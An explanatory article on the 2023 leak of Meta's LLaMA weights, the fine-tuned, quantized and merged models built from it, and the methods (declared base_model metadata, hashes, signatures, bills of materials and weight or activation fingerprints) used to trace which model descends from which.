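# Leaked and rehosted model weights, and how the ancestry of fine-tuned models is traced

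## The 2023 LLaMA leak and the models built on it

In artificial intelligence, lineage tracing means working out which models descend from which others. It is needed because a trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and publish the result under a new name, which may give no hint of the old one.

The problem became widely visible in March 2023, when someone leaked LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Within a month, academics and hobbyists had turned it into chatbots and got it running on phones. In July, Meta let the public download a successor, Llama 2. People have since published millions of derivatives, which are models made from another model's weights, and most have no reliable record of which models they came from.

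### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model predicts what comes next in a text by multiplying the input, layer after layer, by large tables of numbers called weights. LLaMA came in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Finding good values for these weights, which is called training, took a great deal of computing. Training the smallest size took 82,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a chatbot made from LLaMA. A model like LLaMA, which other people use to make their own, is called a base model.

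On 13 March 2023, a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions paired with suitable answers (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). Fine-tuning is training that starts from an existing model's weights instead of from random numbers. The run took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, and cost less than $100. Training the base model took 82,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but after such a short run most of them stay close to their old values, and tests that look for ancestry in the weights rely on that closeness.

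A cheaper way to fine-tune a model is to train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The trainer freezes the original weights and learns only a small correction to them. For a table of weights W, the corrected table is W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 numbers in total. A LoRA version of Alpaca could circulate as a small file that is useless without LLaMA 7B. Its maker could also add the correction to the original weights and publish the complete set, which would look like the weights from any other fine-tuning run.

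Quantization stores each weight at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, LLaMA 7B takes up about 13 gigabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) ran a 4-bit version of about 4 gigabytes on a laptop. Quantization involves no further training, but it changes almost every stored number slightly, so a simple file comparison no longer matches the copy to its source.

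Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging each weight with its counterparts. Someone could average Alpaca with the 7-billion-weight version of Vicuna, the LMSYS chatbot, because both come from LLaMA 7B and their weights line up. The merged model would have two parents, and making it would take no training.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Alpaca is also an example of this. Taori and colleagues started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, and used them to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate the 52,000 training examples for under $500. Alpaca's weights are therefore modified LLaMA weights, but much of its style comes from text-davinci-003, whose weights the Stanford group never had. For instance, Alpaca's answers are short because text-davinci-003's were. Someone who judged Alpaca's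 ancestry by its style could easily identify the wrong parent model.

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave an example of its effect. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it. Safety fine-tuning changes the same weights as any other training, so someone who has the weights can undo its effects with more training.

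### From gated release to public download

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, arguing in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few outsiders had the computing power to study large models, and that smaller ones would let more people work on problems such as bias and false statements. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size, and that it ran on a single graphics processor. Anyone could get the code, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case, under a noncommercial licence meant to "prevent misuse".

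This arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March a torrent, a link for downloading files from other users' computers, appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan. (Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March.) Someone then opened a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's files, to add the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, in order to "save bandwidth". On 4 March another pull request offered links to copies on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

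Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, helped spread the leaked models and described how in an interview transcript he posted under the name shawwn. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, but he noticed that the files he already had included the download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and it downloaded the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About ninety minutes later, he had uploaded a full copy to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and had pointed a download script to it.

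The same link could probably have exposed the leaker. Presser assumed that Meta generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could look up whose it was. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier behind, but said it was in the model itself. Presser had looked through the files, and his account is more specific. If he was right, the identifier was stored alongside the weights rather than in them, so anyone who copied only the weight files did not copy the identifier. It could help find the person who leaked LLaMA, but not the models that others later built on it.

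The leaked files were almost certainly genuine. An engineer named Matthew Di Ferrante compared them with the version Meta distributed and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not discuss the leak with The Verge, but it did not deny it. In a statement to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) notes that the company also said it would not give up its open research practices. Meanwhile, Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub applied one of them (Meta, 2023) to 403 repositories.

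By then LLaMA was moving onto ordinary hardware. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs quantized models without a data-centre processor. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records the next few days. On 11 March somebody ran the 7-billion-parameter version on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). It ran on a phone at 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and on an older phone at one second per token on 14 March.

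### Alpaca, Vicuna and the published differences

The Stanford group published Alpaca's training data and recipe but withheld its weights and asked Meta for guidance. They wrote that Alpaca was for academic research only, because it inherited LLaMA's noncommercial licence, OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models, and they had not designed adequate safety measures. Their public demonstration filtered harmful content and watermarked every answer with a statistical pattern in word choice, which let others recognise Alpaca's text with some probability. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people who had the weights or trained a similar model themselves could bypass both measures. They later closed the demonstration, citing its cost and the weakness of the filters.

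Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a team from universities including Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, made it by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site. Training took a day on eight processors and cost about $300.

Both groups reported, on thin evidence, that their models came close to OpenAI's. Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 in a blind test, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the other model's 89 times. LMSYS had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions, a test it called "fun and non-scientific", and Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's total. The evidence for the low costs is stronger, and those costs mattered more for what came next, because anyone with LLaMA's weights could produce a usable chatbot for a few hundred dollars and give it a name of their own. LMSYS also warned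 that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately, so a chatbot's answer about what it is cannot establish which model it came from.

LMSYS wanted to release Vicuna's weights, but LLaMA's licence stood in the way, since a full set of Vicuna weights is in large part a set of LLaMA weights. The answer was to publish only the difference. As LMSYS's *FastChat*, the project's code page, explains, the team released "delta weights" to comply with the licence, and users added them to the original:

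Vicuna = LLaMA + delta

A short script can add the delta to LLaMA's 13 billion weights, number by number, on a computer with enough memory. The delta can't be used without LLaMA's weights, so in principle only people Meta had approved could use Vicuna, but anyone who had downloaded the torrent could do the addition too. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how open various models are, lists another chatbot published this way, CarperAI's StableVicuna, and notes in its entry that a leaked version of LLaMA's weights is widely circulated.

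Deltas also made ancestry easier to trace. A delta gives the right result with only one base model, so its publisher has to name that model, and any user can check the claim by doing the addition. A delta can still omit an intermediate model. CarperAI made StableVicuna by training Vicuna further, but its delta applies to LLaMA 13B, so the addition confirms the link to LLaMA without showing the link to Vicuna. Once someone uploads the combined weights under a new name, only the publisher's word links the file to LLaMA.

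On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses, subject to an acceptable use policy. Developers could now publish complete derivatives, so they no longer needed to publish deltas. Having the weights no longer suggested that anyone had broken a rule. Meta might instead want to know whether a derivative's publisher had followed the licence, which depends on whether the model comes from Llama at all. Meta also released chat versions of Llama 2. Unlike the first LLaMA, these had been through safety fine-tuning, which other people could then try to remove.

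### What people expected in March 2023

Much of the argument over the leak was about whether a shortage of good models had been limiting misuse. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish thought it had, and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported a more general worry from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He argued that because nobody knew everything these models could do, each additional copy raised the odds that someone would find a dangerous ability in a model already in wide circulation. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, objected that Meta had ended up with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. The CyberScoop article found some reassurance in the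 technical skill that harmful fine-tuning would require, but this soon became less reassuring, as Alpaca's developers published their recipe within days and Vicuna's published their training code within the month.

In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, doubted that the leak would have much effect. They argued that false text was already very cheap to produce, so making it cheaper would not bring a flood of disinformation. They also pointed out that only slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and they knew of no documented wave of malicious use. But they thought a model that holds a personalised conversation can persuade people better than a mass message can, and that this was the most likely source of harm, in both fraud and disinformation.

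The evidence available three months later slightly supported their view. When Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June, the actual uses of LLaMA they cited were automated profiles and chats on the dating service Tinder and the Alpaca demonstration. They named no fraud campaign, but nobody could monitor the use of private copies, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. The senators' main point was that released weights stay available to criminals permanently, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

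The leak raised equally large hopes. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, compared it to the open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, which let developers take the model apart and build on it. Di Ferrante welcomed open systems as a guard against a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. Presser, in the shawwn transcript, predicted that people would have their own ChatGPT on a laptop, probably within a year and at most within two, and estimated that the benefits would be at least ten times the harms. If anything, that timing was too cautious, since Alpaca appeared a week after the interview.

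Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that if people abused a good-faith release, companies would trust academics less and share less. But Meta, at least, released Llama 2 four months later on far looser terms. Supporters of open-source AI came to see Congress as the greater danger. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, experts objected to the senators' letter.

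### Three questions about ancestry

The senators asked Zuckerberg what Meta had done to track the "distribution, repurposing, and end use of LLaMA". A comparison like Di Ferrante's is enough for unmodified copies. For everything else, there are three separate things to find out, and a method that settles one may not help with the others.

Two models are related if their weights descend from a common ancestor or if one descends from the other. Alpaca and Vicuna 7B are related because both descend from LLaMA 7B. Alpaca is not related to text-davinci-003, even if they sound alike, because it was trained on that model's outputs and did not inherit its weights. The question of whether two models were related came up in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu that people suspected had leaked from the French company Mistral.

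Another question is which model came from which. Proof that two models are related doesn't answer it. Alpaca and Vicuna 7B are related, for example, but neither is the other's parent. Upload dates are a poor guide, since people can publish an old model late. A company that accuses a rival of copying needs to answer this question, because otherwise the rival can reply that the company copied from it, or that both started from the same public base.

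The last is what was changed between the parent model and the copy. A 4-bit copy of Llama 2's chat version and a copy that someone has retrained to stop refusing requests have the same parent, so a test of ancestry alone could give the same result for both. The retraining is what matters to a hosting platform deciding what to take down, or to a regulator worried about misuse.

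## How models are copied on public platforms and what record is kept

Most copying of models now happens openly on Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can create a repository, a public folder for a model's files. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 model repositories there. Users created about 100,000 of them in 2022 and 1.1 million in 2025. Each repository has a place to name the model's parent, but the platform leaves it to the uploader to fill in.

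### One model and its copies

Mistral 7B, a base model from Mistral, is a typical starting point. Its repository holds the weight files, a configuration file that gives the number and size of the layers, and a model card. The card is a text file that describes the model and starts with labelled fields for details such as licence and language. Mistral trained the model from scratch, so it has no parent model to record.

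A user called l3utterfly fine-tuned Mistral 7B and published it as mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. Its weight files differ from Mistral's, so a simple file comparison finds no match. Its weight matrices have the same shapes as Mistral's, but this is weak evidence of descent because a developer can copy a model's design and train it from scratch. OpenLLaMA's matrices, for instance, have the same shapes as LLaMA's but contain none of its weights. The title of l3utterfly's model identifies the parent because l3utterfly chose to include the name.

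To run the fine-tune on a laptop, someone would convert it to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for checking lineage, explains that the conversion rounds the weights and, for Llama-type models, also reorders some rows of the weight tables. Hugging Face advises putting quantized (rounded) copies in a separate repository. That repository has its own model card, so whoever did the conversion has to copy over anything the old card recorded.

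Hugging Face's documentation gives a merge of l3utterfly's model with another user's InfinityRP-v1-7B as an example. The merged model's card can list both parents, but the list doesn't include the proportions in which they were mixed. A reader can look those up only if the maker also publishes the merging program's settings file. The list includes only the immediate parents, so to trace the merge back to Mistral 7B, a reader has to open each parent's card in turn, and can't get past a card that names no parent.

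A third party can download any of these models and upload the same files from another account. The new repository has a different owner, name and date, and whatever model card the copier writes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) lists two such copies, stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive and Wan_2.1_ComfyUI_repackaged, among the ten most downloaded models that were less than a year old in August 2025.

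### The base_model field

Uploaders name a model's parent in the card's base_model field. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, they enter the parent's address on the site, or a list of addresses for a merge. The platform then shows the parent on the model's page and lets users search for the parent's derivatives. A model can be listed as an adapter, a merge, a quantized copy or a fine-tune, but not as a plain copy. The platform determines the category unless the uploader sets it by hand.

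Model cards are optional, according to Hugging Face's course, though some training software fills in card fields automatically. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the base_model field as "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". Even a correct entry identifies only a repository, not a particular set of weights, and the repository's owner can later replace the files.

Hugging Face's staff sometimes follow up on missing entries one at a time. A staff member posting as julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked bartowski, a prolific publisher of quantized models, to fill in the `base_model` field. Bartowski replied, "I'll have to include that from now on". In *Add metadata and improve model card*, another staff member, nielsr, proposed adding the parent and licence to a model's card. The company has also asked volunteers to submit such corrections by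 hand.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models specify their parent, so more than 70% had no recorded parent when the site had just over 1.5 million models. Bin Adil and Aamir understate the share, putting it at over 60% in July 2026, when the site had 2.9 million repositories. They took that figure from the same paper, which gives it as the share of models with no card at all.

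The 60% figure probably goes back to an earlier analysis of more than 800,000 models, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024). About 36% of those models had no card. The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to check the other cards, and about 35% of these had no useful information about the parent, which brings the total to roughly 60%. Many of the remaining cards named only the original base model, not the models in between. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, which would be about a fifth of all models. Later counts of missing cards are much closer to 36% than to 60%. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), for example, puts the share at over 31% in March 2025.

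These figures don't exactly measure the share of models with a missing parent, because some models were trained from scratch and have no parent. A card's text can also name the base model when the metadata field is empty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on 2,055 derivatives whose base models were already known. With the metadata fields removed, the program searched the rest of each card for model names and found the right base model in 54.3% of cases. It would do worse on models whose publishers had disclosed nothing. Even when the information has been written down, it may be on GitHub or in a research paper. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) ranks this scattering and undocumented base models together as the worst obstacles to tracing lineage, for both publishers and users of models.

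### Family trees built from declared parents

The declared links are incomplete, but there are enough of them to show how models spread. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models and the model cards of the 67% that had one. They drew an arrow from parent to child wherever the metadata named a base model. A family with no merges forms a tree, because each model has one parent. A merge has several parents and can join separate families.

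IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives. Developers made eighteen of them directly from the base model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but the family still reached five generations. Many other families are also wide and shallow. Across the site, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links from parent to child, but only 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 of three. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

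Copying methods vary with what the models do. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 documented models and found that merges were about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Quantization was also common among language models, but fewer than 0.15% of the vision models were quantized copies.

Laufer and colleagues then asked how much children resemble their parents. They treated each model's metadata as its DNA and turned it into a list of numbers, one for each term, that gave more weight to terms few other models used. For two lists v₁ and v₂, they calculated:

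similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The result is 1 if the two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. This comparison used only fine-tunes. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two children of the same parent were more alike than parent and child. If the changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes would separate them instead of one. The children must therefore tend to change in the same direction. Five other measures of similarity showed the same general pattern.

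This finding is about labels, though, and may have little to do with weights. People who use the same training program can end up with the same tags and model card template, so similar metadata is a poor guide to which model came from which.

Licences changed on 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links. For each pair of the twenty most common licences, Laufer and colleagues noted which one more often replaced the other. They then ranked the licences in a single order in which the replacement came later than the licence it replaced for 132 of the 140 directions recorded and 84% of the individual changes. Restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, mostly come early in this order, and permissive ones come later. Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it bans sexually explicit uses. Its most frequent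 replacements are Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain neither rule.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness would also explain much of the pattern, since an uploader can pick a familiar licence from a menu. The labels don't show which explanation is right, or whether a particular change broke the parent's licence.

When a parent and its derivative both had model cards, the derivative's card was about half as long on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated. Derivatives also tended to list fewer languages, increasingly just English. The task label changed on 23% of the links between parents and derivatives.

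All of these results depend on the parents that publishers declare, a limitation that Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. The missing links are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, models in the recorded families almost always have cards, while models without cards mostly sit outside them. If someone hides a model's parent to escape the parent's licence, the licence figures don't include that model, so 15% could be too low. And if publishers often name the original base model instead of the immediate parent, the real trees are deeper and narrower than the recorded ones.

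### Who makes the copies people download

Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 instead of counting models, which would treat an unused model the same as one with a million users. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For most comparisons, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

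Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while that of users with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Much of this traffic goes through accounts that specialise in repackaging other people's models. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, one such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It and two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, together had over 22%.

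For the most popular models, this evidence depends less on what uploaders declared. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to research 2,875 heavily downloaded models, including what each was derived from, because the site's metadata often lacked this information. Download counts show that many people now get a model from an account that didn't train it and depend on that account to name the original, but the counts are weak evidence of what people did with the files.

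### File hashes

A hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Hashes are therefore very good for finding exact copies. They are also easy to obtain, because Git LFS, a common system for storing large files, identifies each file by its hash. But neither a fine-tuned model nor an unrelated one will match the original's hash, and comparing hashes can't show which of the two is closer to the original.

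Files with identical weights can have different hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found that llama.cpp's quantization program can write a file path from the user's computer into the model file, so they had to hash each table of weights separately to get a fair comparison.

Hashes could still link a quantized copy to its parent if someone repeated the quantization and got an identical file. Liu and Tsai tested how often this is possible. One problem is that computers can round differently. GGUF's 4-bit formats store weights in small blocks, each with a scale and a set of low-precision codes, and a weight is roughly the scale times its code. The quantization program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some builds of the program calculate a × b + c with a single rounding, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.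 This small difference can lead the program to choose another scale, which changes the stored codes. With default settings, an Apple computer and a Linux computer produced different files in three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai tried. Changing one compiler setting made all four match.

Liu and Tsai then checked 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. In 148 cases the full-precision weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, but none of the 198 recorded the computer setup used for the quantization. In a trial on four of bartowski's models, they couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the information on the model cards. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision chosen for each table, they reproduced seven of the eight 4-bit and 8-bit files exactly. An exact match is excellent evidence of parentage,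 and publishers could make it possible by recording a few more settings. Checking a fine-tune this way would require repeating the training run.

### Signed models

A cryptographic signature shows who published a file. The publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can then check that the files match the list and that the expected publisher signed it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) launched a standard format for signed models, with contributors from companies including Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Meta.

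A few large publishers have adopted signing. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and IBM has released signatures for Granite models. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. It isn't clear how many models on Hugging Face are signed. OpenSSF points out that sites like Kaggle and Hugging Face generally don't show whether an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to produce.

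Signatures do little to help trace a model's lineage, because they cover only the files that the publisher signed. IBM's signature on a Granite base model would fail to verify on any altered derivative, just as it would on an unrelated model. Whoever made the derivative could sign it too, but that would show only who published it. Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a tampered copy. Someone who re-uploads a signed model can also leave the signature out.

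### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software, with the licence and origin of each part. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI models and datasets. In principle, a derivative model's bill could name its parent model and include the parent's bill.

Erfan and colleagues tested how much of a bill of materials they could fill in from what publishers already provide. They used a public tool to generate a CycloneDX file for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average file scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. About 73% had a licence and 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.2%, went beyond placeholder text.

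These scores don't show how many publishers supply their own bills, because the researchers generated all the files. They are also a poor measure of recorded ancestry. Erfan and colleagues report coverage for individual fields, but none of those fields is for the parent model, so a file could score well with no parent listed. Many of the 269 files that shared the top score were for quantized or redistributed copies.

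Liu and Tsai describe a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, under which a quantized model would come with the hashes of both its own file and the original weights. Readers would still have to trust the publisher's claim that the quantized file came from those weights, or repeat the quantization to check it. For most existing models, nobody recorded the parent at all. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that bills of materials for AI will remain theoretical until there is a reliable way to recover such missing information.

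## Testing from the weights whether two models share an ancestor

When nobody has recorded a model's parent, someone with the model's weights can often identify the parent by comparing them with the weights of likely candidates. Ordinary training leaves traces of ancestry, which researchers call intrinsic fingerprints because nobody has to plant them. Some methods compare the weights number by number, while others compare summaries of the weights or the models' internal calculations. Most produce a similarity score, but one produces the probability that unrelated models would match at least as well by chance.

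### Why ancestry shows up in the weights

Before training starts, a program fills the model's weight tables with random numbers. It generates them from a single number called a seed, and a different seed gives entirely different tables. Training then makes many thousands of small adjustments to the weights.

A weight's final value depends heavily on its starting value, partly because a model can learn the same thing in different places. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculators with their own incoming and outgoing weights. In a simplified example, unit 12 might learn to respond to French words in one training run and unit 9,000 in another, and both models would work equally well. Two models trained on the same data can therefore behave alike even though their weights have almost nothing in common when compared position by position.

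Fine-tuning keeps each unit in its position and mostly preserves its weights, so a fine-tuned model's weights usually look like its parent's with a little noise added.

### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test is to write all of each model's weights as one long list and compare the two lists, usually by cosine similarity, the same formula that Laufer and colleagues applied to metadata. Identical lists score 1. In unrelated lists, the products of weights in the same position are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel when added, so two random lists of 7 billion numbers would typically score within about 0.00001 of zero.

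*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA 7B with ten of its descendants. Alpaca scored 0.9991 and Vicuna 0.9980. The lowest score was 0.9952, for a model with extensive further training in Chinese. Four models of the same size trained from scratch scored between 0.003 and 0.015. These scores are higher than chance would give, probably because some weights, such as the scaling factors between layers, are positive in every model. The highest of the four was Llama 2 7B, which does not descend from LLaMA despite its name, because Meta trained it from a new random start.

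Quantization barely affects the score, because the rounding errors are small and point in all directions. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Their program reads only a sample of the weights, taken from the same positions in every model, so it read just 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

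It is hard to train a descendant until its weights no longer resemble its parent's without ruining the model. Zeng and colleagues repeated Alpaca's fine-tuning with an added penalty for resembling LLaMA 7B. As the cosine similarity between the two models' weights fell, the new model's average score on eight standard benchmarks quickly dropped to the level of random guessing. This was a single short training run, and someone with more time and computing power might do better.

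A more basic weakness of the cosine is that the two lists have to line up. It can't compare models whose tables have different sizes, and reordering a model's hidden units lowers the score even though the model works the same. To get around the reordering problem, Zeng and colleagues compared products of weight tables. A model's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, use certain tables in pairs. In the standard design, only the product of a pair affects the output, and that product stays the same when someone reorders the two tables in matching ways. On this measure, Alpaca scored 0.9995 against LLaMA 7B, the two models trained further in Chinese scored 0.94 and 0.91, and the four independent models scored at most 0.03.

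Zeng and colleagues also designed a way for companies to use the method without publishing their weights. The owner converts the products into a picture, so that models with the same base get similar pictures, and adds a cryptographic proof that the picture came from the weights.

Both comparisons work well after ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA training and moderate further training in a new language. The evidence on heavier training is less consistent. A common test case is Llemma, a mathematics model built from Code Llama, which Meta had built from Llama 2 7B. The two stages together added about 700 billion tokens of training. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine of 0.0098 between Llemma and Llama 2, no higher than for an unrelated model. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.505 for the same pair.

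The difference may come from how each group lined up the weights. Zhang and colleagues also report a cosine of only 0.025 for WizardMath, a much lighter fine-tune, but it scored 0.9994 when they compared products of tables. If a developer adds even one entry to a model's vocabulary, one table grows and every later weight in the list shifts position, which would produce this pattern. Comparing the models table by table avoids the problem.

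### Layer statistics and singular values

A cruder summary of the weights can survive changes that stop the lists from lining up. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation, or spread, of the numbers in each attention table. Each layer has four of these tables, so a 32-layer model gives four curves of 32 points each. They rescale every curve to the same average and spread, then calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model has more layers, they stretch the shorter curve to fit. The models can differ in width, because each table contributes only one number.

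The curves changed little in several documented cases. NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from Llama 3.1 70B, and the two models had almost the same curves. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba converted its Qwen-1.8B into a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. But unrelated models can have similar curves too. Most pairs of models in the comparison had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, and pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A few dozen points that rise and fall smoothly don't contain much information. The paper's accusation that Huawei had built its Pangu model from a Qwen model was soon disputed.

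Singular values describe a table more fully. A weight table turns one list of numbers into another, stretching it in some directions and shrinking it in others. The singular values are the amounts of stretch, from largest to smallest. Wang and colleagues multiply paired attention tables and calculate the singular values of the products. They keep the largest values, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and average the squared differences between the two models' values. If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm finds the best match between layers without changing their order.

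This works because fine-tuning mainly affects the small singular values, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, so the large ones remain as evidence of the original training. *Diffract*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly found that singular values barely changed after longer training on mathematics, code and other text. The models adapted mainly by changing the directions in which they stretched their inputs.

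### Comparing what the layers calculate

Another approach is to run both models and compare their activations, which are the numbers that a layer outputs as it processes a text. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the same 200 questions. For each model they made a table of 200 rows and 200 columns that showed how similar its activations were for every pair of questions. They then measured how well the two models' tables agreed, using centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

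CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the activations of the two models, and HSIC is a standard measure that grows as their similarity tables agree more closely. A CKA of 1 means both models treat the same questions as similar to the same degree. The tables have 200 rows and columns whatever the size of the model, so the method can compare a model with a pruned version that has had weights or whole units removed. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the result.

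In one middle layer, derivatives of Llama 2 7B scored 0.997 on average against the original, and unrelated models scored 0.222. Llemma still scored 0.996. The method also recognised models with up to 90% of their weights removed, although the most heavily pruned models produced very poor text.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same models. The scores below are for comparisons with Llama 2 7B. The scales differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

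| Model | How it was made | Cosine of weights | Singular values | Activations (CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Llemma 7B | very long further training | 0.505 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Pruned Llama 2 7B | 70% of weights removed, then retraining | 0.783 | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | whole units and layers removed | 0.000 | 0.889 | 0.932 |
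| Llama2-7b-func-call-slerp | merging | 0.999 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Camelidae-8x7B | expansion into a mixture of experts | 0.020 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | unrelated | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.251 |
| OPT-6.7B | unrelated | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.269 |

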